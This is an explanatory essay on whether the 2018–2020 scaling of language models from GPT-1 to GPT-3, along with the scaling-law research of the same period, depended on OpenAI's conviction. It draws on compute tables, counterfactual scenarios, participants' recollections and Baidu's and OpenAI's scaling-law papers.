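# Did the language-model scaling push of 2018 to 2020 depend on OpenAI's conviction?

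## What was scaled up between 2018 and 2020, and what would "depended on OpenAI" mean?

Between June 2018 and May 2020, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, trained three language models called GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. GPT-3 was about 1,600 times the size of GPT-1 and took nearly 3,800 times as much arithmetic to train. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers also published scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a language model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it. Here, "the scaling push" means the three models and this research together.

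Little of the method was secret. Google researchers had published the underlying network design in 2017. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of GPT-3 as much like that of GPT-2, but with a larger model, more varied text and a longer run. Fitting such a model onto the available machines was difficult, but Google and Nvidia had published solutions to that kind of problem. OpenAI differed mostly in its decision to spend money on larger models. The question is whether another laboratory, especially Google, would have made the same decision at about the same time.

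### The terms, with numbers

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. The GPT models predict every token from the ones before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of those predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Some language models fill gaps instead. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained Google's model of the same name by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. This training suits a model to classifying a text or finding an answer in it, but not to writing one.

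Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3 had 175 billion. The amount of training text grew as well. GPT-1 learned from about 5 gigabytes, a few thousand books, according to OpenAI's announcement of June 2018. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

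The 2017 design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Until then, the leading networks for text had been recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence in order and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer computes weights that determine how much each token draws on each of the others, and it does this for all positions at once. The work therefore spreads well over many processors, which is a large part of why transformers could grow so much. The bigger of the two original versions had 213 million parameters and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

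Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Developers then usually fine-tuned the model by training it a little more on labelled examples of one task. Pretraining took far more computation than fine-tuning. GPT-1's pretraining occupied eight GPUs for a month, while Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results in an hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU (Google's own AI hardware). OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to work without fine-tuning. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts examples of the task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in OpenAI's tests, and the model's parameters don't change.

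Training compute is the total arithmetic of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Brown and colleagues estimated it with a simple rule. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way forward through the network, and twice as much again on the way back, when the corrections to the parameters are worked out. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3:

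6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The same quantity is 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The rule holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters on each token. GShard, a Google translation system of June 2020, had 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Its training took 1.33 × 10²² FLOP, about 4% of GPT-3's, by the figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a Google-led study. Even among dense models, more parameters doesn't always mean more training compute. Meena, the Google chatbot of *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), had 2.6 billion parameters but took roughly three times the compute of T5, a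 Google model with 11 billion.

### The models

Most of the figures in the table below come directly from the developers. For Megatron-LM, Nvidia's enlarged version of GPT-2, the compute is calculated with the six-operations rule from 157 billion training tokens. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported 300,000 training steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. T5 has two estimates, a lower one from OpenAI and a higher one from Google. The last entry, Gopher, comes from DeepMind, a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google. Its total, from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), includes intermediate results that the machines computed a second time to save memory. OpenAI's way of counting would give about 5.0 × 10²³. The size of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, is from a survey, *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), and the dates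 of RoBERTa and GShard are from the wiki *Timeline of large language models*. A dash means that these sources give no figure for compute.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (big) | Google | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Vaswani and colleagues |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | about 110 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | OpenAI; Devlin and colleagues |
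| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | Devlin and colleagues; Brown and colleagues |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | – | OpenAI |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | 355 million | 4.3 × 10²¹ | Brown and colleagues |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ (calculated) | Shoeybi and colleagues |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 3.3 to 4.1 × 10²² | Brown and colleagues; *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
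| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*; *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | – | Brown and colleagues |
| April 2020 | BlenderBot | Facebook | 9.4 billion | – | *A Roadmap for Big Model* |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Brown and colleagues |
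| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion (sparse) | 1.3 × 10²² | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
| November–December 2020 (published December 2021) | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ | Rae and colleagues |

Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the largest dense model in the table belonged first to Nvidia, then to Google, then to Microsoft. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, but it took less than three times as much compute to train as Meena, a chatbot Google had announced four months earlier. Measured by compute, Google was already working on the same scale as OpenAI.

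### Three claims

"The push depended on OpenAI" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

- Without OpenAI it would not have happened. Taken literally nobody could ever check this, since "never" has no end date. A usable version is that no laboratory would have trained a GPT-3-like model for many years. Ben Cottier, who compiled a database of such models, defines one as a dense pretrained language model with training compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater.
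- Without OpenAI it would have happened later. Here the answer is a number of months, and a delay of four months is a very different finding from a delay of four years.
- Without OpenAI it would have taken another form. Some laboratory would have spent as much at about the same time, but on a sparse translation system, say, or a gap-filling model in the line of BERT, or a chatbot that stayed inside the company. The world might then have had the compute without few-shot learning, or without published scaling laws.

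OpenAI's absence could have both delayed the scaling push and changed its form. Evidence against the claim that the push would never have happened without OpenAI may not rule out a delay. For example, Gopher shows that DeepMind was able to train a model larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020. But DeepMind's researchers could have read the GPT-3 paper by then, so Gopher doesn't help establish when they would have tried without that paper.

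### Three ways of taking OpenAI out

Each of these claims compares the real world with an imagined one, and "without OpenAI" does not settle which.

Suppose nobody founds OpenAI in 2015 and its future staff work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3, had both worked at Google before. They might have made the case for scale there, with far more computers but many more people to persuade. Removing OpenAI could also have changed Google's own work. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of Google's BERT the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two, and they presented BERT as fixing a weakness of GPT-1, which could use only the words to the left. Without GPT-1, Google might still have built something like BERT, since pretraining was already an active field (OpenAI itself named earlier work that GPT-1 built on), but perhaps at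 a different time or in a different form.

Now suppose that OpenAI exists but stays with game-playing and robotics, where much of its effort went in 2018. The people who believed in scale would then work for a company doing something else, and Google would not have them either. I would guess that this causes a longer delay than if OpenAI had never existed, so whether scaling depended on OpenAI varies with which alternative we imagine.

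This version also requires management to have tightly controlled what staff worked on. GPT-1 ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, an experiment small enough that someone at the company might have done it whatever the company's plans, but a company devoted to games would have refused the follow-up.

Or suppose that OpenAI stops after GPT-2. This is the most plausible of the three scenarios, because OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and the same worry could have ended the series. But GPT-2's results were public by then, along with OpenAI's expectation that more compute and data would improve them. OpenAI also acknowledged that some researchers were able to reproduce the work, and some soon did. GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2 from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had appeared by May 2019, and OpenAI listed it in its follow-up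 six months after the GPT-2 announcement. Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter version came in September. Only the scaling-law research and the last tenfold increase in size would be missing, so the delay should be the shortest of the three.

### What conviction consists of

The scaling hypothesis is the belief that making simple networks much larger, with more data and compute, is enough to produce far more capable systems. Conviction is holding that belief strongly enough to commit a large share of one's resources before there is proof. A laboratory can have one of its three parts (the belief, the large commitment, and the willingness to act before proof) without the others.

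By 2019, researchers widely agreed that larger models did somewhat better. Shoeybi and colleagues opened their paper with this point, and OpenAI noted that others had published hypotheses like its own. The belief that another tenfold increase would still help was much less widely accepted. When Microsoft's Turing-NLG doubled the size of Nvidia's model, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues quoted researchers who concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised accuracy by another 8 points.

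Willingness to spend is a separate matter. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found a bug in the filter that should have removed test questions from the training text. They did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much, so in effect they had one attempt. Google's spending on Meena, by contrast, suggests that it had the money, but not necessarily that it believed general text prediction was the thing to spend it on.

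Someone must also have the authority to allocate the computers. Training Gopher took 4,096 of Google's TPU chips for 920 hours, more than five weeks, and a researcher can't take that many chips from colleagues just by being sure of the scaling hypothesis. The GPT-3 paper lists Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish as having predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Amodei as having designed and led the research. At OpenAI, the people who believed in scaling had this authority or worked closely with someone who did. If other laboratories had plenty of believers and lacked only this access to authority, then the push depended more on how OpenAI was organised than on what its people thought.

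### What would count as evidence

The best evidence against dependence would be a plan for a comparable model, with computers assigned to it, from before outsiders knew of GPT-3. Independent measurements of the gains from scale, such as those the Chinese company Baidu made in 2017, are weaker evidence because they bear on whether only OpenAI held the belief but are little help in judging who would have paid to act on it. The best evidence for dependence would be that a rival had the chips, the data and the design, considered building a very large language model and declined, or that it changed course after reading the GPT-3 paper. In either case, the date of a training run matters more than the date of publication. Gopher, for example, was published a year after it was trained.

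Models released after May 2020 are harder to interpret, because GPT-3 had by then shown that money spent on scaling would not be wasted. Its imitators probably moved sooner than they otherwise would have, so the gap between GPT-3 and the next such model probably understates how long the delay would have been without OpenAI. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because a laboratory with a similar plan may have dropped it after OpenAI published, or never disclosed it, which would make OpenAI look more alone in the public record than it was.

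## Why did OpenAI bet on larger language models?

In a little over three years, OpenAI went from a network trained on product reviews, through two smaller GPT models, to GPT-3. It published its findings at each stage, so outsiders can see how much evidence it already had for building the next model.

### A network that read reviews

In early 2017, researchers usually taught a computer to tell a positive review from a negative one by showing it thousands of labelled examples. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) instead trained a network only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews, then examined what it had learned.

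Earlier attempts to learn from unlabelled text had given weaker results than training on labelled data. The three OpenAI researchers suspected that the models had been too small and that their training text, in one well-known case a collection of novels, had too little in common with the tests. So they chose 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. They used a recurrent network, an older design, with a single layer of 4,096 units and about 82 million parameters. It trained for a month on four GPUs.

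A simple classifier that used only the network's internal state then sorted film-review sentences into positive and negative with 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test. The previous record was 90.2%, from thirty models combined. One of the network's 4,096 units carried nearly all of the information about sentiment. On a set of longer film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers held this "sentiment neuron" at a positive value, the network generated praise, and at a negative value it generated mostly complaints. The training text had no sentiment labels, but keeping track of sentiment presumably helped the network predict what a reviewer would write next.

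The method also had a clear limit. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold, and a method that simply counted words and phrases was slightly more accurate (95.6% against 95.2%). Radford and colleagues called this plateau a "capacity ceiling" and attributed it partly to the narrow training text, since product reviews contain little about hospitality or location. For future work, they proposed a better, larger model and a wider mix of text.

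GPT-1 and GPT-2 roughly followed that plan, which dates from two months before Google published the transformer. But it was a suggestion at the end of a paper, alongside others about network design, and pursuing it didn't require much money.

### GPT-1: a better network and a hint about size

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They replaced the recurrent network with a 12-layer transformer that could take in 512 tokens at a time. They trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, going through the collection 100 times. Books suited this training because they contain long stretches of continuous text. Another dataset of about the same size had shuffled sentences, so a model couldn't learn from it how one sentence leads to the next.

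After fine-tuning, GPT-1 beat the best published results on 9 of 12 tasks. It raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on reading questions from Chinese school English exams. But on the sentiment test from the previous year it scored 91.3%, below the 93.2% that a recurrent network of the same type as the sentiment neuron's had since reached.

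In its announcement, OpenAI reasoned that more compute and data were an obvious thing to try, because the training run had been small and improvements in predicting text had closely tracked improvements on the tasks. It listed this as one of three research directions, along with cleverer fine-tuning and a better understanding of why pretraining helps.

The researchers had also tried using GPT-1 without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. Specialised systems did far better, but the model's scores on tasks attempted this way rose steadily as it got better at prediction. At the end of the announcement, OpenAI estimated that the training run had used 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute and wrote that it was increasingly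 interested in how the compute it used related to the results. Scale was therefore a research interest at OpenAI by June 2018, but the company had spent little money on it.

### GPT-2: the same thing, larger

GPT-2 kept GPT-1's design almost unchanged. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) trained four versions, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest was the same size as GPT-1. They trained the models on text from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from other users, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading.

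They wanted variety because many web pages happen to demonstrate tasks. An English article may quote a French phrase and then translate it, for example. A model that can translate will predict the next words of that article better than one that can't. Radford and colleagues therefore speculated that a large enough model would learn to do many tasks just by learning to predict text. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled seeing something like this. When the prompt was a list of house prices and floor areas, the model continued the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

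GPT-2 set records on 7 of 8 standard datasets for text prediction without training on them. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, equalling or beating three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. Larger versions of GPT-2 did better. On LAMBADA, the last-word test on which Turing-NLG later gained so little, the four versions scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest.

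Radford and colleagues described the pattern as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the model's size adds about the same amount to the score. They also reported that all four versions still underfitted the text, so a larger model or a longer training run could learn more from it. These results were encouraging to anyone deciding whether to continue scaling.

A sceptic could have read the same table differently. The gain on LAMBADA per doubling of model size fell from about six points to four and then to three. Part of that decline is expected as a score approaches 100%, but it doesn't look like a reason to spend a hundred times more. Most of the practical results were also poor. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and Brown and colleagues acknowledged that by 2020 its CoQA score was more than 35 points behind the best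 fine-tuned system. In February 2019 OpenAI itself described GPT-2's scores on such tasks as far from the state of the art.

### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

GPT-2 had taken tens of petaflop/s-days to train, and GPT-3 took 3,640. The design was again nearly the same, though GPT-3 had 96 layers and could process 2,048 tokens at a time. Getting enough text was harder. OpenAI's researchers started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled better-quality text such as GPT-2's training set. Filtering left 570 gigabytes, to which they added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection.

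Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to test few-shot learning, in which the prompt includes examples of the task. In one experiment the prompt contained words with stray punctuation between the letters, each followed by the clean word, and then a new garbled word for GPT-3 to restore. With an instruction and no examples, GPT-3 got 8% right. With one example it got 45%, and with 100 it got 67%. It retains nothing from the examples after the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training text, which suggests that GPT-3 works out the task from the prompt. The ability to translate, by contrast, must come from training. For many tasks in between, they could not tell whether GPT-3 learns something new from the examples or recognises something it learned in training.

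They also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. The table below gives results for four of the eight sizes on Natural Questions, TriviaQA's quiz questions, and SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. "No examples" means the prompt contained at most an instruction. All figures are percentages except the SuperGLUE average, which mixes accuracy with similar scores.

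| Parameters | Natural Questions, no examples | Natural Questions, few-shot | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, few-shot | SuperGLUE, no examples | SuperGLUE, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 40.6 | 50.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.4 | 9.7 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| 13 billion | 7.8 | 21.0 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 14.6 | 29.9 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 73.2 |

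Larger models contain more knowledge, and on most tests the examples in the prompt also improve their scores more. On SuperGLUE, the examples added about 10 points to the smallest model's score and 15 to GPT-3's. TriviaQA is an exception among the largest models, perhaps because GPT-3 could already answer so many of the questions without examples. The difference is clearest on LAMBADA. When the researchers presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with examples, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, while GPT-3's rose by 10, to 86.4%.

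Some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. The 13-billion-parameter model could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. It had not simply memorised them, since a search of the training text found fewer than 1% of the three-digit addition problems. OpenAI had used its scaling laws to forecast how well a larger model would predict text, and the error stayed close to the trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute. But it could not use them to forecast arithmetic, so somebody still had to believe that better prediction would turn into something useful.

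By the usual standards of the field, GPT-3 was not a clear success. Its few-shot score on the SuperGLUE test was 71.8, against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues do not seem to have thought that size alone would solve these problems. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, and might already be doing so, and they suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images.

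### Conviction, as the participants remember it

The word "conviction" is in this story largely because of Sutskever. In May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that conviction had been the missing piece before deep learning's breakthrough of 2012, when he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained a network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Deep learning had long had the right ideas, he said, but had needed data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. The remark is good evidence of how Sutskever thought about research, and as OpenAI's chief scientist he was in a position to act on that thinking, but it does not explain why OpenAI built GPT-3.

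Amodei's recollections are more detailed. He now heads Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. While at OpenAI he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and as he described it to Patel, it held that clever methods matter very little and only about seven things matter much:

- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a game
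- two technical matters that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network

GPT-3 fits this description well, but a very large game-playing agent would too. Amodei told Patel that the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular".

The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei said that he had held this hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant results he saw inside the company, since he told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017. Or he may be wrong by a year. He told Patel that "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton with a similar message, followed "a couple years later". Sutton published it in March 2019, which fits 2017 better. Either date puts the memo before GPT-2, so someone senior at OpenAI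 was arguing for scale before the company had much evidence from language. The date matters only for the stronger claim, that Amodei saw all this before GPT-1 worked.

He has also given two accounts of how sure he was. He told Fridman that he "really got conviction" somewhere between 2014, when he worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and 2017. To Patel he described himself in 2019 as 50/50, and as thinking success much more likely than other people did. The second account is more believable, partly because it is less flattering. It also makes better sense of the decision. If a training run costs C and would be worth V should scaling work, it is worth trying when

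p × V > C

where p is the chance of success. At a 50% chance the payoff has to be twice the cost, and at 5% it has to be twenty times the cost. OpenAI didn't need certainty to act differently from its rivals. It needed to put the odds noticeably higher than they did, or the payoff.

Both men have a stake in how this history is told, because each went on to found a company whose standing and ability to raise money come partly from his having been right about scale early. However, Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever might have reached the view first and that several people came to it at around the same time, which weakens any claim to unique foresight, including OpenAI's.

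Reactions to GPT-3 give some independent support to the idea that the belief was uncommon. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop held some months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. The writer Gwern Branwen, in the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, likewise contrasted GPT-3 with a general belief that such abilities required complicated designs and fancy algorithms. This surprise suggests that only a minority would have bet on larger models beforehand, though it doesn't tell us how many people that was.

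### Money, games and robots

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns (at 100 times their stake for the first investors). In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Brown and colleagues trained all their GPT-3 models on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

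Documents from the dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who sued the company in 2024, suggest that OpenAI's motive for seeking money predated GPT-2 and was broader than building a larger language model. In its published reply to the suit, OpenAI said it realised in early 2017 that advanced AI would take enormous amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. It discussed a for-profit company with Musk later that year, but the talks failed over who would control it. The reply included an email of December 2018 in which Musk told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and did so to defend itself, but an email written at the time is still better evidence than an interview given years later. This one shows Musk pressing OpenAI's leaders about money two months before they announced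 GPT-2. The early-2017 date, which would put the worry before GPT-1 as well, comes from OpenAI's own later account.

OpenAI's results from large amounts of computing in those years came mostly from a video game, Dota 2. In August 2017 one of its agents beat a professional player in a one-on-one version of the game, and in April 2019 a team of five agents beat the world champions at the full game. Training the team took about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months by OpenAI's count, which is at least eight times what GPT-2 took during the same period. The company was also working on a robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019.

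Until 2019, OpenAI's largest commitment of compute was to a game, Dota 2. Its leaders believed in scale and were trying it on several problems at once. They came to favor language because the results were good and because, as Amodei told Fridman, there were trillions of words to train on. The Dota project also makes GPT-3 look less reckless. GPT-3 was a roughly hundredfold jump from GPT-2, but OpenAI had already carried out a training run about a fifth as large as GPT-3's and had people who knew how to keep such a run going for months.

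### One bet or several steps?

GPT-1 and GPT-2 each cost little by the standards of a large laboratory, and each was a nearly obvious next step from a published result. Any team could have read the sentiment neuron paper and the GPT-1 announcement and decided to train a model ten times larger. The researchers needed only an interest in the question and a few dozen GPUs, not extraordinary faith.

GPT-3 is harder to describe that way, because OpenAI went past the obvious next size. A cautious laboratory would have followed GPT-2 with a model of 10 or 20 billion parameters and looked at the results before going on. OpenAI's own 13-billion-parameter model suggests what those results would have been. It took 268 petaflop/s-days to train, could barely add, and scored 66.9 on SuperGLUE with examples in the prompt. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2018 with about a fortieth of the parameters,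 scored 69.0 (on a slightly different set of questions, so the comparison is rough). A manager who saw those results might well have refused to fund a run that needed nearly fourteen times as much compute. The scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead that didn't depend on such scores, and Microsoft's cluster provided the compute.

If each model had been only a small step up from the last, OpenAI would have been easy to replace, because it published its results as it went and others could have taken each step a little later. Its judgement of the odds would have mattered most in the leap to GPT-3. Laboratories moving up one size at a time would probably have got there too, but only after paying for an intermediate model whose results were a fairly weak argument for building the next.

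Other laboratories might have scaled up a different kind of model. From 2018 on, OpenAI's researchers kept testing what their models could do without fine-tuning, and they kept to models that predict text from left to right. Brown and colleagues conceded that much recent work had found other designs better for fine-tuning, and guessed that a model of GPT-3's size trained to fill gaps in text would outperform GPT-3 when fine-tuned. A laboratory that judged its models by their fine-tuned scores could have scaled up just as steadily, with equally good reasons at every stage, and ended up with a very large gap-filling model.

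## What did Baidu measure in 2017, and what did OpenAI add in 2020?

The scaling laws helped OpenAI justify GPT-3 at a time when its smaller models still did badly on many tests. OpenAI wasn't the first to find such laws. Six months before GPT-1, nine researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed that the errors of several kinds of neural network fall along a smooth, predictable curve as the training data grows (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*). Their curves look much like those OpenAI published in 2020, but someone planning a large model would have drawn different conclusions from the two papers.

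### Power laws and exponents

Both groups scored a language model by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Over n tokens of text that the model has not seen before, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty. Text is never that predictable, so the loss must level off above zero.

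A power law relates the loss to some quantity x, such as the amount of training data:

L = a × x^(−β)

Multiplying x by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−β), however large x was to begin with. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, loss against x is therefore a straight line with slope −β, and changing a moves the line up or down without tilting it. Researchers can train small, cheap networks, draw the line through their results and extend it to predict the loss of networks that nobody has built yet.

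For language, β is small. It was −0.0656 for Baidu's word models, so ten times the data cuts the loss by 14% (10^(−0.0656) is 0.86). A loss of 4.0 would fall to 3.44, and the typical probability of the correct word would rise from 1.8% to 3.2%. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times the data.

### Baidu's experiments

Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task they took a leading network, shuffled its training data and cut out subsets. Each subset was about twice the size of the one before, and the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest.

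They then searched for the network size that did best on each shard, judging every candidate on the same held-out examples. In most cases they also searched for the best batch size (how many examples the network processes before each parameter update) and learning rate (how large each update is). They then plotted the lowest error for each shard against the amount of data.

Changing the network size at each step mattered because a small network eventually runs out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. Very small datasets also broke the pattern. Image networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object did little better than guessing. Between these limits, every task followed a power law.

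| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, words | −0.0656 | 14% |
| Language model, characters | about −0.094 | 19% |
| German-to-English translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| ImageNet image recognition, first guess | −0.309 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of error. On ImageNet, for example, the exponent steepens to −0.488 if the network is allowed five guesses. But the gap between speech and language is too wide for the different measures to explain fully. Ten times the data halved a speech recogniser's errors but cut a word model's error by only a seventh. This may help explain why a company could believe in these curves without wanting to spend heavily on language models.

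The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, roughly 75 times as much as GPT-1's training run, though not necessarily on the same chips. The longest runs lasted six weeks, and the largest models often exceeded a single GPU's memory.

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better network designs shift the curve down without making it steeper, and this result had the most bearing on strategy. Two very different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent on word prediction. Doubling the depth of one made it about 1.5% less accurate, but its relative gain from each increase in data stayed the same. Changing the training algorithm for the character models lowered their curve by about 5% and barely altered its slope.

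This finding supports spending on scale, because a better design lowers the loss once, while more data keeps lowering it. But the exponent is only −0.0656, so cutting the loss by 5% takes 2.2 times as much data, and a researcher who preferred to look for better designs could cite the same result.

Later research has both supported and qualified it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fitted nearly equal exponents to an older and a modern transformer, −0.089 and −0.093. But Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that many improvements are now thought to help little or not at all in small training runs and more in large ones.

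### Earlier learning curves

Hestness and colleagues extended earlier research on learning curves, which show how error depends on the number of training examples. Theorists in the late 1980s had worked out upper limits on the error. In the early 1990s, Amari and others calculated that the error should fall as a power law with an exponent of −0.5, −1 or −2. Baidu's exponents were usually much closer to zero, mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, and its researchers could not explain them.

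Measurements were rarer than theory. In 2001 Banko and Brill tested programs that choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and Hestness and colleagues later read those results as a power law. Amodei and his colleagues at Baidu published a similar curve for speech in 2016, using a network of fixed size. In 2017 Sun and colleagues reported that image recognition improves with the logarithm of the amount of data, rather than as a power law. Baidu's new contribution was to find power-law curves in four fields and to measure how large the network should be for each amount of data.

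Researchers still disagree about what causes the curves. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks through artificial networks of points and found scaling laws even where the data contained no power laws. If scaling laws appear this readily, any laboratory that looked carefully would probably have found them.

### OpenAI's three laws

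Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied only language, and mostly used transformers instead of recurrent networks. Amodei guided the project. Its models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and its datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, drawn from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. The team fitted separate laws for the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C in petaflop/s-days:

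L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each law applies when the other quantities aren't limiting the model. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and ten times the data by 20%. Baidu's 14% for data is not directly comparable, since Baidu counted whole words and OpenAI counted word fragments. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, because the extra compute is split between a larger model and more text.

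The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. The shape of a transformer hardly affected its loss, and a very wide one with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. Recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so the type of network mattered more than its shape.

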